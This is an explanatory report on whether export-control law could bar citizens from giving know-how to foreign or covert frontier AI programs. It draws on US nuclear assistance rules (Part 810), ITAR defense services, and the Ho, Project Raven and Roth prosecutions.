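# Legal controls on citizens who help foreign AI programs: nuclear and arms-export rules as models

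## What kind of law follows a person abroad?

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and technical information may leave the country, and who may receive them. Most of these laws apply to the things being exported, but some apply to people and forbid a country's citizens, and usually its permanent residents, to give foreigners certain kinds of technical help, even when the helper is abroad. The best-known examples are American: the nuclear assistance rules called Part 810, which rest on a 1954 statute, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. Neither was designed for AI, and whether governments could build something similar for AI is an open question.

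This question would matter most if several governments agreed to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the research that produces them), or to pool it in one joint international project, and barred private firms from continuing alone. This has not yet happened. The firms could hand over their chips and model files, but their researchers would still have know-how, the skill and unwritten technical knowledge that a person can pass on by working, advising or teaching. Some researchers would join the project and some would change fields, but others would get offers from abroad. These might include a post at a laboratory in a country outside the agreement, consulting work by video call, or a place in a covert program, meaning a secret effort by a state or a private group that breaks or avoids the agreed limits. A researcher could accept without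 taking any documents, because the new employer would want the know-how.

### Things and people

An item control attaches to a thing, such as a chip, a file or a design, and follows it across borders. The main American example is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover goods, software and technology that are civilian or "dual-use" (having both civilian and military applications). Under *Part 734*, which defines their scope, they apply to every item in the United States and to all items of US origin "wherever located".

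An American company that ships an AI chip from California to Singapore may need a licence under American export regulations, depending on the chip, the destination and the buyer. If the Singapore buyer later sends the chip to a third country, the same regulations apply again, even though the buyer is not American and the chip has already left the United States. The regulations can also cover a computer that a foreign company built, usually if controlled American components make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily restricted countries. For some sensitive items there is no minimum.

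A person control applies to people because of their nationality or residence and limits what they may do anywhere. For example, an American engineer living abroad might explain to colleagues at a local laboratory why the training run for their AI model keeps failing. No item crosses a border, the chips and code may be local, and the engineer may be the only US connection. To forbid this help, the US government would need a rule about the engineer's conduct.

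The two kinds of control are less distinct than this pair of cases suggests, because the EAR's "items" include information. BIS defines "technology" as information in any form, including speech, that is necessary for activities such as the development, production or use of an item. Someone who describes a controlled manufacturing process in conversation therefore releases technology, and needs a licence to the same extent as someone who mails the drawings.

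A person can export technology without leaving the country. When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. If an engineer in Boston explains controlled technology to a colleague from India who is on a temporary work visa, the engineer has exported it to India. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR treats it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

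The deemed-export rule is still an item control. It applies only if the information itself falls under the regulations, and BIS excludes information that is already public and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. An engineer who tells a foreign team which of six experiments to run first, or that a strange result is probably a software bug, could save the team months without passing on anything that matches an entry on a control list.

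Lawyers call this sort of help technical assistance, meaning help given through work, advice, training or instruction, whether or not any document, code or equipment changes hands. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bromley and Maletta (2018) treat it as a means of transfer separate from software and technical data. The Department of Energy's nuclear rules, *10 CFR Part 810*, make the same distinction. They list instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services among the forms of "assistance", which "may involve" a transfer of technical data but need not.

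### Whom the rules cover, and when

Person controls in American law usually apply to a "US person". A working definition is a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or asylee under US protection, or an entity organised under US law. The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* explains that each agency sets its own legal definition for the exports under its authority, and these definitions differ in important ways.

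The EAR's rules on what Americans may do for foreign weapons programs also treat anyone in the United States as a US person. A French researcher visiting San Francisco is therefore a US person under those rules until they leave the country. The ITAR definition has no such clause, so the same visitor is a foreign person under the arms rules (*§ 120.63 Foreign person*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Part 810 applies to all persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that handles Part 810, gives as examples a US citizen, a Delaware corporation, and a US corporation's wholly owned subsidiary set up under foreign law (*Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation*, 2016). The EAR definition mentions the foreign branches of American companies but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

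AI firms recruit from all over the world, so it would matter a good deal exactly who counts as a US person. An American citizen who leaves a barred firm for a laboratory overseas remains a US person under any of these regimes. A colleague who was on a temporary visa generally does not once back home, though they may know just as much.

A licence is government permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Not everything a regime covers needs one. BIS cautions that an item can be "subject to the EAR" and still be exported without a licence, because other parts of the regulations determine whether one is required.

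Most licence requirements start from a list of sensitive items, which officials draw up and exporters check their products against. A catch-all control applies because of what the person knows about the end use or the end user. The European Union applies catch-all controls to exports of cyber-surveillance products that are not on any list. A list gives people fair warning, but it goes out of date, and quickly in a field like AI. Catch-all controls cover things that nobody thought to list, but every exporter or adviser then has to find out what the customer is doing.

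The broadest controls are catch-all controls that apply to people as well as items. BIS says its authority covers certain activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or certain military-intelligence uses. These controls depend on the foreign project's purpose, so even ordinary help can need a licence.

Three departments run the American regimes that matter here:

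- The Department of Energy administers Part 810, under which people and companies need its authorization before they assist in producing plutonium or enriched uranium outside the United States, and the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that this holds regardless of where the activity takes place.
- The Department of State administers ITAR, which covers arms, the technical data that go with them, and "defense services", a term that includes help and training for foreign persons "whether in the United States or abroad", in the words of the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations).
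- The Department of Commerce administers the EAR through BIS; they are mostly item controls, with a narrower set of rules on the "support" that US persons may give to certain foreign activities.

A single project can fall under more than one of these regimes.

### Making rules and making arrests

A state can make laws that bind its citizens in other countries, but it has much less power to enforce them there. International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the authority to make rules for people and events, from jurisdiction to enforce, the authority to arrest a fugitive, seize evidence or inspect a building.

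The classic statement of both comes from the *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey that the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The judges held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws to persons and acts outside their territory. They also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. In the handbook chapter *International jurisdiction law*, the legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert points out that the first holding allows more than states actually do. In practice, a state that legislates for conduct abroad relies on one of a few recognised grounds.

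Nationality is one of those grounds, and Ryngaert calls it largely uncontested. The traditional argument for it is based on allegiance. A state protects its citizens abroad, so they owe its laws some respect while they are there. Some scholars reject this, arguing that a crime in a distant country need not disturb public order at home. That objection is fair for a bar fight but weaker for help to a foreign weapons program, where the home state may be among those at risk. In such cases, governments can also invoke a second recognised ground, the protection of their own security.

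Many states limit nationality jurisdiction to serious offences, or to conduct that is also a crime where it happens. Ryngaert finds no sign that international law requires either limit. That leaves a government free to punish a citizen for work that is legal, and even welcome, where the citizen does it. BIS says that, under its own regulations, a person who complies with foreign law must still comply with American law.

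The legal basis for controlling what people do abroad is weaker when they are not citizens. Some states now base criminal jurisdiction on residence, apparently without objection from others. The United States has applied its sanctions to foreign companies because Americans controlled them, and it kept doing so after other governments protested. A person control would therefore meet little legal resistance abroad if it covered American citizens, but might meet much more if it covered the foreign subsidiaries of American AI firms.

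Laws that follow a person abroad are hard to enforce there because police cannot arrest someone in another country without that country's consent. States have occasionally done so anyway. After Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council passed a resolution on the matter. The United States had a suspect named Alvarez-Machain forcibly taken from Mexico, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the abduction did not bar his trial. Such cases are rare, and few governments would accept the diplomatic damage over a consulting contract.

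An engineer working abroad can commit an offence under American law but will not face American police while staying there. The risk of arrest begins when the engineer travels home or to a country willing to hand him or her over. If the host government wanted the engineer's help, it has little reason to cooperate with American authorities.

### Know-how and trade secrets

Even at home, know-how is harder to control than a file. A company can encrypt a file, record who opened it and search a laptop for it, and an official can describe it well enough to put it on a control list. When someone leaves with know-how, no log records it, and nobody can make them give it back. They may not be able to say which parts they learned from which employer, from published papers, or from years of seeing things fail.

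Assistance is also hard to define in a rule. When the Department of Energy revised Part 810 in 2015, it reconsidered an open-ended phrase in its definition of assistance in response to a comment, but kept the phrase so that people could not evade the rule by renaming an activity. Published material raises a similar problem. According to the department, when an American company gives a foreign customer a seminar on nuclear technology based only on public documents, the speaker's interpretation or analysis of those documents may still fall under Part 810 if it is not itself public. The same problem applies to AI, because much of the field's research is open to anyone, and a good part of what an experienced researcher adds is knowing which published methods work.

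Trade-secret law already restricts what departing employees can do with what they know. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. If a researcher leaves with a firm's code, or tells a rival the details of an unpublished training method, the firm can sue, and in serious cases the government can prosecute. But the law does not stop people from using their general skill and experience in the next job. Without that limit, hardly anyone could change employers within a field.

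Trade-secret protection also belongs to the owner, who may license the secret, settle a dispute or decide not to sue. A firm that governments had just barred from frontier AI might have little reason to pay for lawsuits over methods it could no longer use, and might prefer to sell them to a foreign buyer. Under a person control, only the government can give permission, whatever the firm wants, and legislators can write the rule to cover general skill.

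Information also does not come under a person control just because a company keeps it secret. The Energy Department gives price indices and customer lists as examples. A nuclear company may guard these closely, but Part 810 does not cover them, because they have no nuclear technical content.

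## How do the nuclear assistance rules work?

Part 810 rests on section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which bars anyone from taking part, "directly or indirectly", in developing or making special nuclear material abroad without permission. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium containing more than 0.711 percent of the isotope uranium-235 by weight, which is about its share in nature. Permission must come either through a formal cooperation agreement with another government or from the Secretary of Energy, who must first determine that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 amended the section, the Secretary has also needed the State Department's agreement. The Secretary must also consult other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American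 reactors.

The prohibition concerns bomb material, but the Department of Energy reads the word "indirectly" broadly enough to cover power stations and advice, which the text does not mention. Commercial reactors produce plutonium in their spent fuel, so the department treats people who help design or run one abroad, including a retired engineer who advises on fuel rods, as indirectly taking part in producing plutonium.

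### What the rule covers

Section 810.2 of the regulations lists the activities that the prohibition covers. The main ones are converting uranium into forms that reactors and enrichment plants can use, making fuel, enriching uranium, developing or operating reactors, making heavy water, and reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. For reactors, the list covers the reactor vessel and what is attached to it, the equipment that controls power in the core, and anything that touches the primary coolant. It does not cover diesel generators, switchyards, uranium mining, or most work on fusion. An engineer with a diagram of the plant can usually tell whether a component is covered.

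The rule is strict inside that boundary. Operating, installing, maintaining or repairing a reactor each counts as "use" on its own. The rule also sets no minimum amount. NNSA decides each case on its facts and rejects percentage thresholds like those in the EAR.

The rules also cover help given indirectly. American companies are responsible for their foreign subsidiaries, licensees and contractors to the extent that they control them. They must also find out where their help will end up. If a Canadian company asks an American exporter for technology for a Canadian-designed reactor, the exporter must ask where the reactor will be built. If it will be built in a third country that the US government has not approved, officials judge the transfer as though the exporter were dealing with that country directly.

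The deemed-export rule covers foreign nationals employed in the United States. An employer needs permission to show an engineer from China controlled reactor data, but not merely to hire one. The Department of Energy considers all of a person's nationalities, so an employee who is both French and Iranian may need case-by-case approval. A 2015 revision made an exception for foreign workers at NRC-licensed plants who have passed the commission's access checks and signed a confidentiality agreement.

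Other employers must apply and list the worker's education, work history and every country where he or she has lived for more than six months. The worker must also sign a promise never to use the technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose, even after leaving the job. The promise is a weak safeguard, but American law has few other ways to control what a foreign engineer does after going home.

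### What the rule leaves out

Part 810 covers only unclassified technology. Nuclear weapons data comes under separate secrecy law, including the "born secret" doctrine, which treats such information as classified from the moment someone creates it.

The published-information exclusion exempts anything the public can get without restriction, such as magazine articles, open conference talks and what visitors see on a public reactor tour. The rules still cover information that a seller gives only to customers who promise not to share it.

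The fundamental-research exclusion depends on who controls publication. Research that a university does for a company is exempt if the university is free to publish the results, but it is subject to Part 810 if the company may first remove what it wants to keep as a trade secret. A draft paper is exempt before it is published if its authors are cleared to release it and clearly intend to publish all the results. Most research inside AI firms would not qualify, because the firm decides what to publish.

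### Two kinds of permission

Section 810.6 grants a general authorization, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, covering ordinary civilian nuclear technology going to the countries listed in Appendix A of the regulations. Technology going to any other country needs special permission unless the Secretary adds that country to the list. Before 2015, the list instead named the countries that needed special permission. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 77 of them.

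To get on the list, a country normally needs a "123 agreement", a treaty on peaceful nuclear cooperation named after a section of the Act. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026), China and Russia have such agreements but are not on the list, because the government must also have no other policy or security concerns. The Secretary added the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), and Thailand in April 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations by the Department of Energy's count. Chile and Mexico qualify only for particular projects.

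Everything else needs a specific authorization under section 810.7, which the Secretary of Energy grants case by case. Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology always need one, even for a close ally.

| Kind of help | Country on the approved list | Any other country |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reactor design, fuel or operation | No application; report within 30 days of starting | Specific authorization |
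| Safety advice to an existing reactor under international safeguards | No application; report within 30 days of starting | Notice 45 days ahead, then wait for approval |
| Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water | Specific authorization | Specific authorization |
| Anything the helper knows is for a nuclear explosive | Not available | Not available |

### One engineer, two clients

Suppose a power company in Japan asks a retired engineer from an American utility to advise on fuel specifications. Japan is on the approved list, so she can start at once. Within 30 days she must send the department a report giving her name, address and citizenship, the client's details, and the nature, place and dates of the work. She must also confirm that the client has agreed not to pass the technology to an unapproved destination unless she first gets the department's consent. If she works for a consulting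 firm, the firm files the report. If the client later asks about reprocessing its spent fuel, she must apply for authorization before answering.

Now suppose the offer comes from a company in China. If it wants help only with meeting safety standards at a plant already running under international safeguards, she can use the quicker notice procedure. She could then teach the staff how to estimate the probability of accidents, but not how to redesign the plant. If the company is building new reactors, she needs a specific authorization.

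The engineer applies by letter, describing the client, the work, its value and its schedule. An NNSA officer gets a technical review from a Department of Energy laboratory, drafts a recommendation and sends it to the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce and the NRC, which are supposed to answer within 30 days. Officials consider whether the country has a cooperation agreement and accepts international inspections, and how much the help would add to what it can already do. The US embassy asks the Chinese government for a written assurance that it will not use the technology for weapons. The file then goes to the Secretary of Energy. The engineer may not give any controlled help until the signed authorization arrives. The rule would still apply to her if she moved to Shenzhen.

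### How long permission takes

For the 89 specific authorizations granted from 2008 to 2013, GAO found a median of 71 days for the initial review, 105 for the review by other agencies and 125 for the final stage. One application spent 1,035 days in the initial review alone. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reported in *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* that the average processing time had risen from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400.

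The average processing time has since fallen to eight months in fiscal year 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019), after officials began to run reviews in parallel and dropped duplicate ones. An executive order of May 2025 set a target of 30 days from a complete application, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Mini-Nukes for Bases to Outpace Rivals*. But the 30 days exclude time spent waiting for the State Department or for foreign assurances, and NNSA describes the timing of those assurances as unpredictable.

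Applicants waited most of a year even though the Department of Energy received only a few dozen applications annually. It received 27 in fiscal year 2017, according to its *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing FY 2017* (2019). Two years later it received 36, approved 24 and denied four, according to Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021).

### Penalties and enforcement

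Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule, or tries or conspires to, faces up to ten years in prison. If the person meant to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, the maximum is life. The government can also ask a court to stop someone before they provide the help. The department wants people to report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them, and takes such reports into account afterwards.

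For most of the rule's history, these penalties were not enforced. GAO found in 2014 that the department monitored compliance mainly by reading exporters' reports and analysed fewer than one in ten of them in depth. It had never revoked an authorization or referred a suspected violation to the Department of Justice, and it did not know whether it could impose civil fines. Congress settled that question in 2018 by giving it the power. Justice officials knew of no prosecutions from 2008 to 2013.

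### The case of Allen Ho

The first prosecution concerned Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer from Taiwan who bought know-how. He became an American citizen in 1983 and worked for seven years at Westinghouse, the Pennsylvania reactor company. He later became a senior adviser to China General Nuclear, China's largest nuclear power firm, which was state-owned. He also ran his own consulting firm, Energy Technology International, from his house in Delaware.

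According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016), the Chinese company was developing a small modular reactor, a new fuel assembly and a system of detectors inside the reactor core, and it needed someone to check its reactor software. In a 2009 email, Ho told a contact that the Chinese side wanted to "bypass the research stage" and that "budget is no issue". He recruited engineers, many of them retired from Westinghouse, signed contracts with them and arranged their trips to China. He asked one of them not to announce the project, because he did not want to alert their old employer.

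Prosecutors described six American experts without naming them. One was a senior manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. He took the Chinese company some reports from an industry research institute whose members had restricted access to them. Ho later mailed him a cheque for $15,555.20.

Others mostly shared what they knew. A former Westinghouse engineer wrote that he was adding to his notes "as I continue to review in my mind my past work". A fuel specialist helped debug two computer codes that predict how nuclear fuel performs. A Chinese employee thanked him for showing how to prepare test data and find errors, telling him, "You are a real good teacher for me." An AI researcher who helped a foreign laboratory find out why its training run was failing would be giving much the same kind of help.

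Ho knew about Part 810. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Nuclear secrets* (2016), he wrote two letters to the Department of Energy in 2013. One described the work as IT support, such as converting code from one programming language to another. Officials replied within two months that this needed no special permission. The other letter gave a fuller list of the work, closer to what the consultants later described to the FBI. Officials kept asking for more information about that list and never approved it, while Ho kept sending consultants to China.

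A grand jury indicted Ho, his firm and China General Nuclear in April 2016. The main charge was conspiracy to take part in producing special nuclear material in China without authorization, with intent to secure an advantage for China. That charge carried a maximum sentence of life in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. Prosecutors also charged Ho with conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of a foreign government.

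Federal agents arrested him in Georgia on 14 April 2016. A judge denied him bail after prosecutors argued that Chinese operatives might get him out of the country even if he gave up his passports and wore an ankle monitor.

In January 2017 Ho pleaded guilty to conspiracy under the Atomic Energy Act. His lawyers negotiated a plea that omitted any intent to injure the United States or benefit China, and prosecutors agreed to drop the remaining counts, according to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* (2017). The plea deal lowered the maximum sentence from life to ten years. On 31 August 2017 the judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a year of supervised release and fined him $20,000, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to Serve Twenty-Four Months in Federal Prison* (2017).

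King's College London identifies one of Ho's recruits, a TVA engineer, as Ching Ning Guey. Guey pleaded guilty in 2015 and helped the investigators. The Post-Gazette reported in September 2016 that Guey and Ho were the first people charged under this part of the Act, which was then more than sixty years old. CNN (2017) called the prosecution rare when the court sentenced Ho.

The case shows that the government can punish someone for organising the transfer of know-how, including help that consisted of teaching and debugging. But it is a weaker precedent than it looks. Ho's lawyer argued that prosecutors were stretching the statute to cover ordinary commercial consulting, and because Ho pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether they were. When the Post-Gazette reported on the case, Guey was the only consultant prosecutors had charged. Several consultants had thought their work was allowed, because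 Westinghouse itself was selling reactor designs to China. Ho was also easier to arrest than an engineer who had moved to China for good, because he kept a home in Delaware and travelled in the United States.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

Part 810 was workable largely because of the industry it governs, and AI has only some of the same features.

Material matters most in the nuclear assistance rules. Plutonium and enriched uranium have exact physical definitions, and every commercial reactor that runs on uranium makes plutonium. Officials can therefore ask whether someone's help contributes to making these materials, without judging the quality of the advice. AI's closest equivalent is the advanced chip. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licence requirements to chips bound for overseas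 data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

The government can define the hardware, but the same chips also do harmless work, and the bureau had to exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. A ban on helping anyone who runs advanced chips would cover a vast number of ordinary programmers. A narrower ban would have to define frontier AI itself, which has no equivalent of the 0.711 percent line.

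Nuclear work also happens at plants that governments license. The NRC knows who operates each American reactor and who has access to it, and Part 810 relies on those checks for foreign employees. International inspectors visit many plants abroad. AI laboratories have no comparable licence or inspectorate. A joint international project would partly fill this gap, since governments would have a list of its staff and could treat frontier development anywhere else as unauthorized. Unlike nuclear officials, they would not have to separate civilian work from military work. They would still have no list of covert laboratories.

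AI is closer to nuclear power in having a small number of experts. Ho found many of his consultants among the retired staff of a single company, and the department handles a few dozen applications a year. The people who have trained frontier models also work for a small number of firms, so a government could probably identify most of them. However, their skills overlap with ordinary software engineering much more than nuclear experts' skills do. Newcomers to AI can also learn a good deal from published papers and practise on rented computers, while people learning to run a reactor have no equivalent way to practise on their own.

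AI also develops faster than nuclear technology. An eight-month wait for a decision is tolerable for a power station that takes years to build, but a training method might be out of date by the time officials had decided on an application about it.

Nuclear customers also had reasons to cooperate. GAO noted that a Part 810 application is usually the first step in a longer relationship, and later steps, such as buying enriched uranium or reactor components, also need American export licences. A foreign utility that wants to buy these has a reason to deal with consultants who have permission, and its government has a reason to sign the assurances. An AI company that depends on American chips might cooperate for similar reasons, but a covert program that already had its chips would have no such reason and would want to hide the adviser's work from Washington.

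## How do the arms rules reach individual experts?

ITAR is based on the US Munitions List, whereas Part 810 is based on a material. The list is the State Department's catalogue of weapons and military equipment, including related parts, software and technical data. The regulations call anything on it a "defense article". The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the system under the Arms Export Control Act.

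An American who wants to give a foreign person a defense service needs DDTC's permission first. This can be a licence for one service or a technical assistance agreement, which covers several kinds of help. Employees can work under their employer's agreement, but they lose that cover when they leave.

### Three kinds of defense service

The first part of the eCFR's definition of a defense service covers assistance, including training, with a defense article at almost any stage, from design and testing to repair, use and destruction. An American provides a defense service by showing a foreign company how to fix a missile's guidance unit, or by commenting on the unit's design before anyone has built it.

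The second part is giving foreign persons technical data that ITAR controls. Technical data means information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defense article, such as blueprints, plans and instructions. Other ITAR provisions already restrict the export of such data, so this part adds little.

The third part covers military training of foreign units and forces, "regular and irregular". It includes informal instruction, correspondence courses and military advice, even when no defense article is involved. This part matters for former military pilots who train foreign forces. An old exemption covers Americans whom a foreign country drafts into its regular forces. It could matter for a researcher with dual nationality whose other country drafted them into a military AI unit.

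Only the second part depends on whether the information is controlled. An engineer might use only textbooks and published papers to help a foreign company keep its missile stable in flight. She has passed on no controlled data, but she needs permission because she has assisted in the design of a defense article. In *Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of ‘Defense Services’ Catch More*, a commentary on a 2024 proposal to rewrite the definition, the law firm ArentFox Schiff likewise says that a defense service can consist entirely of public information.

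This makes ITAR a better model for controlling know-how than the deemed-export rule, which does not cover public information. A rule modeled on the first part of the ITAR definition could cover an AI researcher's advice on which published methods to use.

### Which AI work counts

The help must still have a link to a defense article or to foreign forces, and the foreign client's plans alone do not create one. According to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, the intended use of an article or service after export, whether military or civilian, does not by itself decide whether ITAR applies. For example, a civilian chatbot does not become a defense article just because a foreign army wants to buy it.

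| What a US person does for a foreign client | Is it a defense service? |
|---|---|
| Designs target-recognition software for a military drone | Yes, because the drone is a defense article |
| Builds a system specially designed to analyse intercepted radio signals for a spy agency | Yes, because the list has an entry for such systems |
| Teaches an army unit to plan operations with a commercial chatbot | Probably, as military training |
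| Finds out why a commercial laboratory's language model is failing to train | Usually not |

The last row covers most of what frontier AI researchers do. The methods for improving a general-purpose model at mathematics or programming are the same whoever uses it, and the researcher is not designing a weapon. An American could therefore spend years improving a foreign laboratory's models without providing a defense service, even if the models later proved good at military planning. That would change if the laboratory were building the guidance system for a drone, or if the researcher also trained the soldiers who used the model.

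### Project Raven

The United States has applied ITAR to people who sold their skills abroad, most famously in Project Raven, a hacking operation that Americans helped run for the United Arab Emirates. Much of the public record comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), whose statement of facts the three defendants accepted under oath. It does not name the companies involved, but the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), a set of papers from a later court file, identifies them as CyberPoint and DarkMatter.

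From about 2009 CyberPoint, an American company, trained and supported an Emirati government agency under agreements that DDTC had approved. Part of the work was "computer network exploitation", which means breaking into computers and phones to collect information. The last agreement, signed in 2014, prohibited the parties from targeting Americans. They also needed a US agency's approval before giving any presentation on hacking or code-breaking. One of the contracts was code-named "Raven", and many of the people who worked on it had come from American intelligence agencies.

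Marc Baier, a former US intelligence employee, rose to run CyberPoint's programs in the Middle East and North Africa. Ryan Adams, who had done intelligence work in the armed forces, was a mission director. Daniel Gericke led a project. According to the statement of facts, Gericke was a military veteran who had never worked in the intelligence community, although press reports called all three men former intelligence operatives.

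In late 2015 the UAE began moving its contracts to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired CyberPoint's managers at higher pay. Baier, Adams and Gericke agreed to join in October and left CyberPoint on 31 December. They kept working for the same government, in the same building and at the same terminals, but DarkMatter did not have the permission that CyberPoint held.

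CyberPoint and its lawyers told the three men, in writing and in person, that the work at DarkMatter would be a defense service and that they would need their own approval from DDTC. They did not apply for it or get a second legal opinion. For the first two months of 2016, they worked beside former colleagues who were still at CyberPoint and got them to reveal details of the licensed work, even though some objected. They also recruited from their old team, offering better pay and a bigger budget.

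In May 2016 Baier paid an American company about $750,000 for software that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. That October he bought a more advanced version from another American company, in a package that cost more than $1.3 million. As delivered, neither tool could collect information from a phone or hide who was behind the intrusion. DarkMatter's staff added spying software, a control screen and anonymous servers, and called the result Karma, which could reach tens of millions of devices. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, a Reuters report from September 2021, describes how the operators used Karma to break into the iPhones of activists who had criticised the UAE's human rights record.

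The seller of the second tool had told Baier that it was "EAR99", the Commerce Department's category for items that are not on any control list and rarely need a licence. But the State Department treated the finished hacking systems as defense articles, under a Munitions List entry for systems specially designed for intelligence purposes. The men had used their skills to turn a lightly controlled item into a heavily controlled one, mostly while working abroad.

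### How the Raven cases ended

Prosecutors charged Baier, Adams and Gericke each with two conspiracies, one to violate the arms export rules and one to commit computer and access-device fraud. In September 2021, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and then drop the charges if the men kept to the terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, based on what they had earned at DarkMatter.

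The men also had to end any work for Emirati security agencies and their contractors within 60 days, and cooperate with the FBI. For three years they needed approval before taking any job that involved hacking, including teaching it or giving paid talks about it. They may never hold an American security clearance or work for the UAE's security agencies.

The State Department brought its own civil cases. It could have sought more than $1.2 million for each violation, but settled with all three men in 2022 for a three-year ban on taking part in any business that ITAR covers. Even after three years, each man must apply for reinstatement. The department said it would have refused permission for some of the work even if the men had asked.

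Gericke's case shows one limit of a rule based on nationality. He stayed in DarkMatter's hacking unit until late 2018, but the State Department's charge against him covers only the period up to February 2017, when he ceased to be an American citizen and a US person. Its charge against Baier runs to November 2019.

Raven also shows how an expert can break the law by changing employers while doing the same daily work. An AI researcher could similarly start at an American firm that has permission to help a friendly government run its models. That government then gives the contract to a local company, which hires her and later asks her to help train new models. A person control can cover each of these moves, because she needs new permission as soon as she leaves the firm that holds it. But she may not realise this unless someone tells her. Former Raven staff told Reuters they had thought the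 work was legal because their superiors assured them that the US government had approved it.

The settlement is weaker evidence that the government can catch such people. Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst who worked on Raven and later became a whistleblower, gave journalists most of the credit for exposing it. No court decided whether the men's work was a defense service. The hacking charges also gave prosecutors a second way to pressure the men, which they would not have with a researcher who only helped to train a model.

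### The Tennessee professor

A jury decided the case of John Reece Roth, an expert on plasma (electrically charged gas) at the University of Tennessee. In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that Roth partly owned, to develop plasma devices for steering military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Roth* (2011), he knew that this type of Air Force funding meant export controls would apply.

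Roth wanted two of his graduate students to help, an American and a Chinese national named Xin Dai. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's and one of the company's principals, objected to Dai. He and Roth agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation broke down, and Dai began to see the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to a test device built for the project.

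When Roth proposed that the Iranian student replace Dai, the university's export control officer looked into the project. Roth told her that the research was already public, but she concluded that it was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on his upcoming trip to China. He went in May 2006 to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, more project reports on a flash drive and a related weapons research proposal on his laptop. Nobody opened the files in China, but he had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

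In September 2008 the jury convicted him of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and one count of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him, at age 72, to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, the judges rejected Roth's argument that the data could not be a defense article because the team planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first. The project's final aim was a military drone, and the controls apply to every stage of such a project. An AI researcher who helped a foreign team with the early, harmless-looking stages of a weapons project could therefore be providing a defense service.

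Roth's appeal also disputed the meaning of "willfully", because the Act punishes only wilful violations. He wanted the jury to decide whether he had known that the material was on the Munitions List. The court held that prosecutors need to prove only that a defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. It reasoned that people who export military technology are educated and have unusual access, so they are unlikely to break the law innocently. Several other federal appeals courts had ruled much the same way, although one seemed to require more. Roth raised the point at the Supreme Court without success, as Export Law Blog reported.

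If courts read an AI rule the same way, a researcher could not escape conviction by claiming to have misunderstood a technical threshold. But prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge, and in both Roth's case and Raven they could point to explicit warnings. A government could create that evidence in advance by sending a written warning to every researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory.

The Act also bars courts from reviewing whether an item belongs on the Munitions List. If the State Department added a type of AI model to the list, a defendant could dispute whether their work fell under the new entry but could not challenge the entry itself, except on constitutional grounds.

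### The proposal to drop the link to weapons

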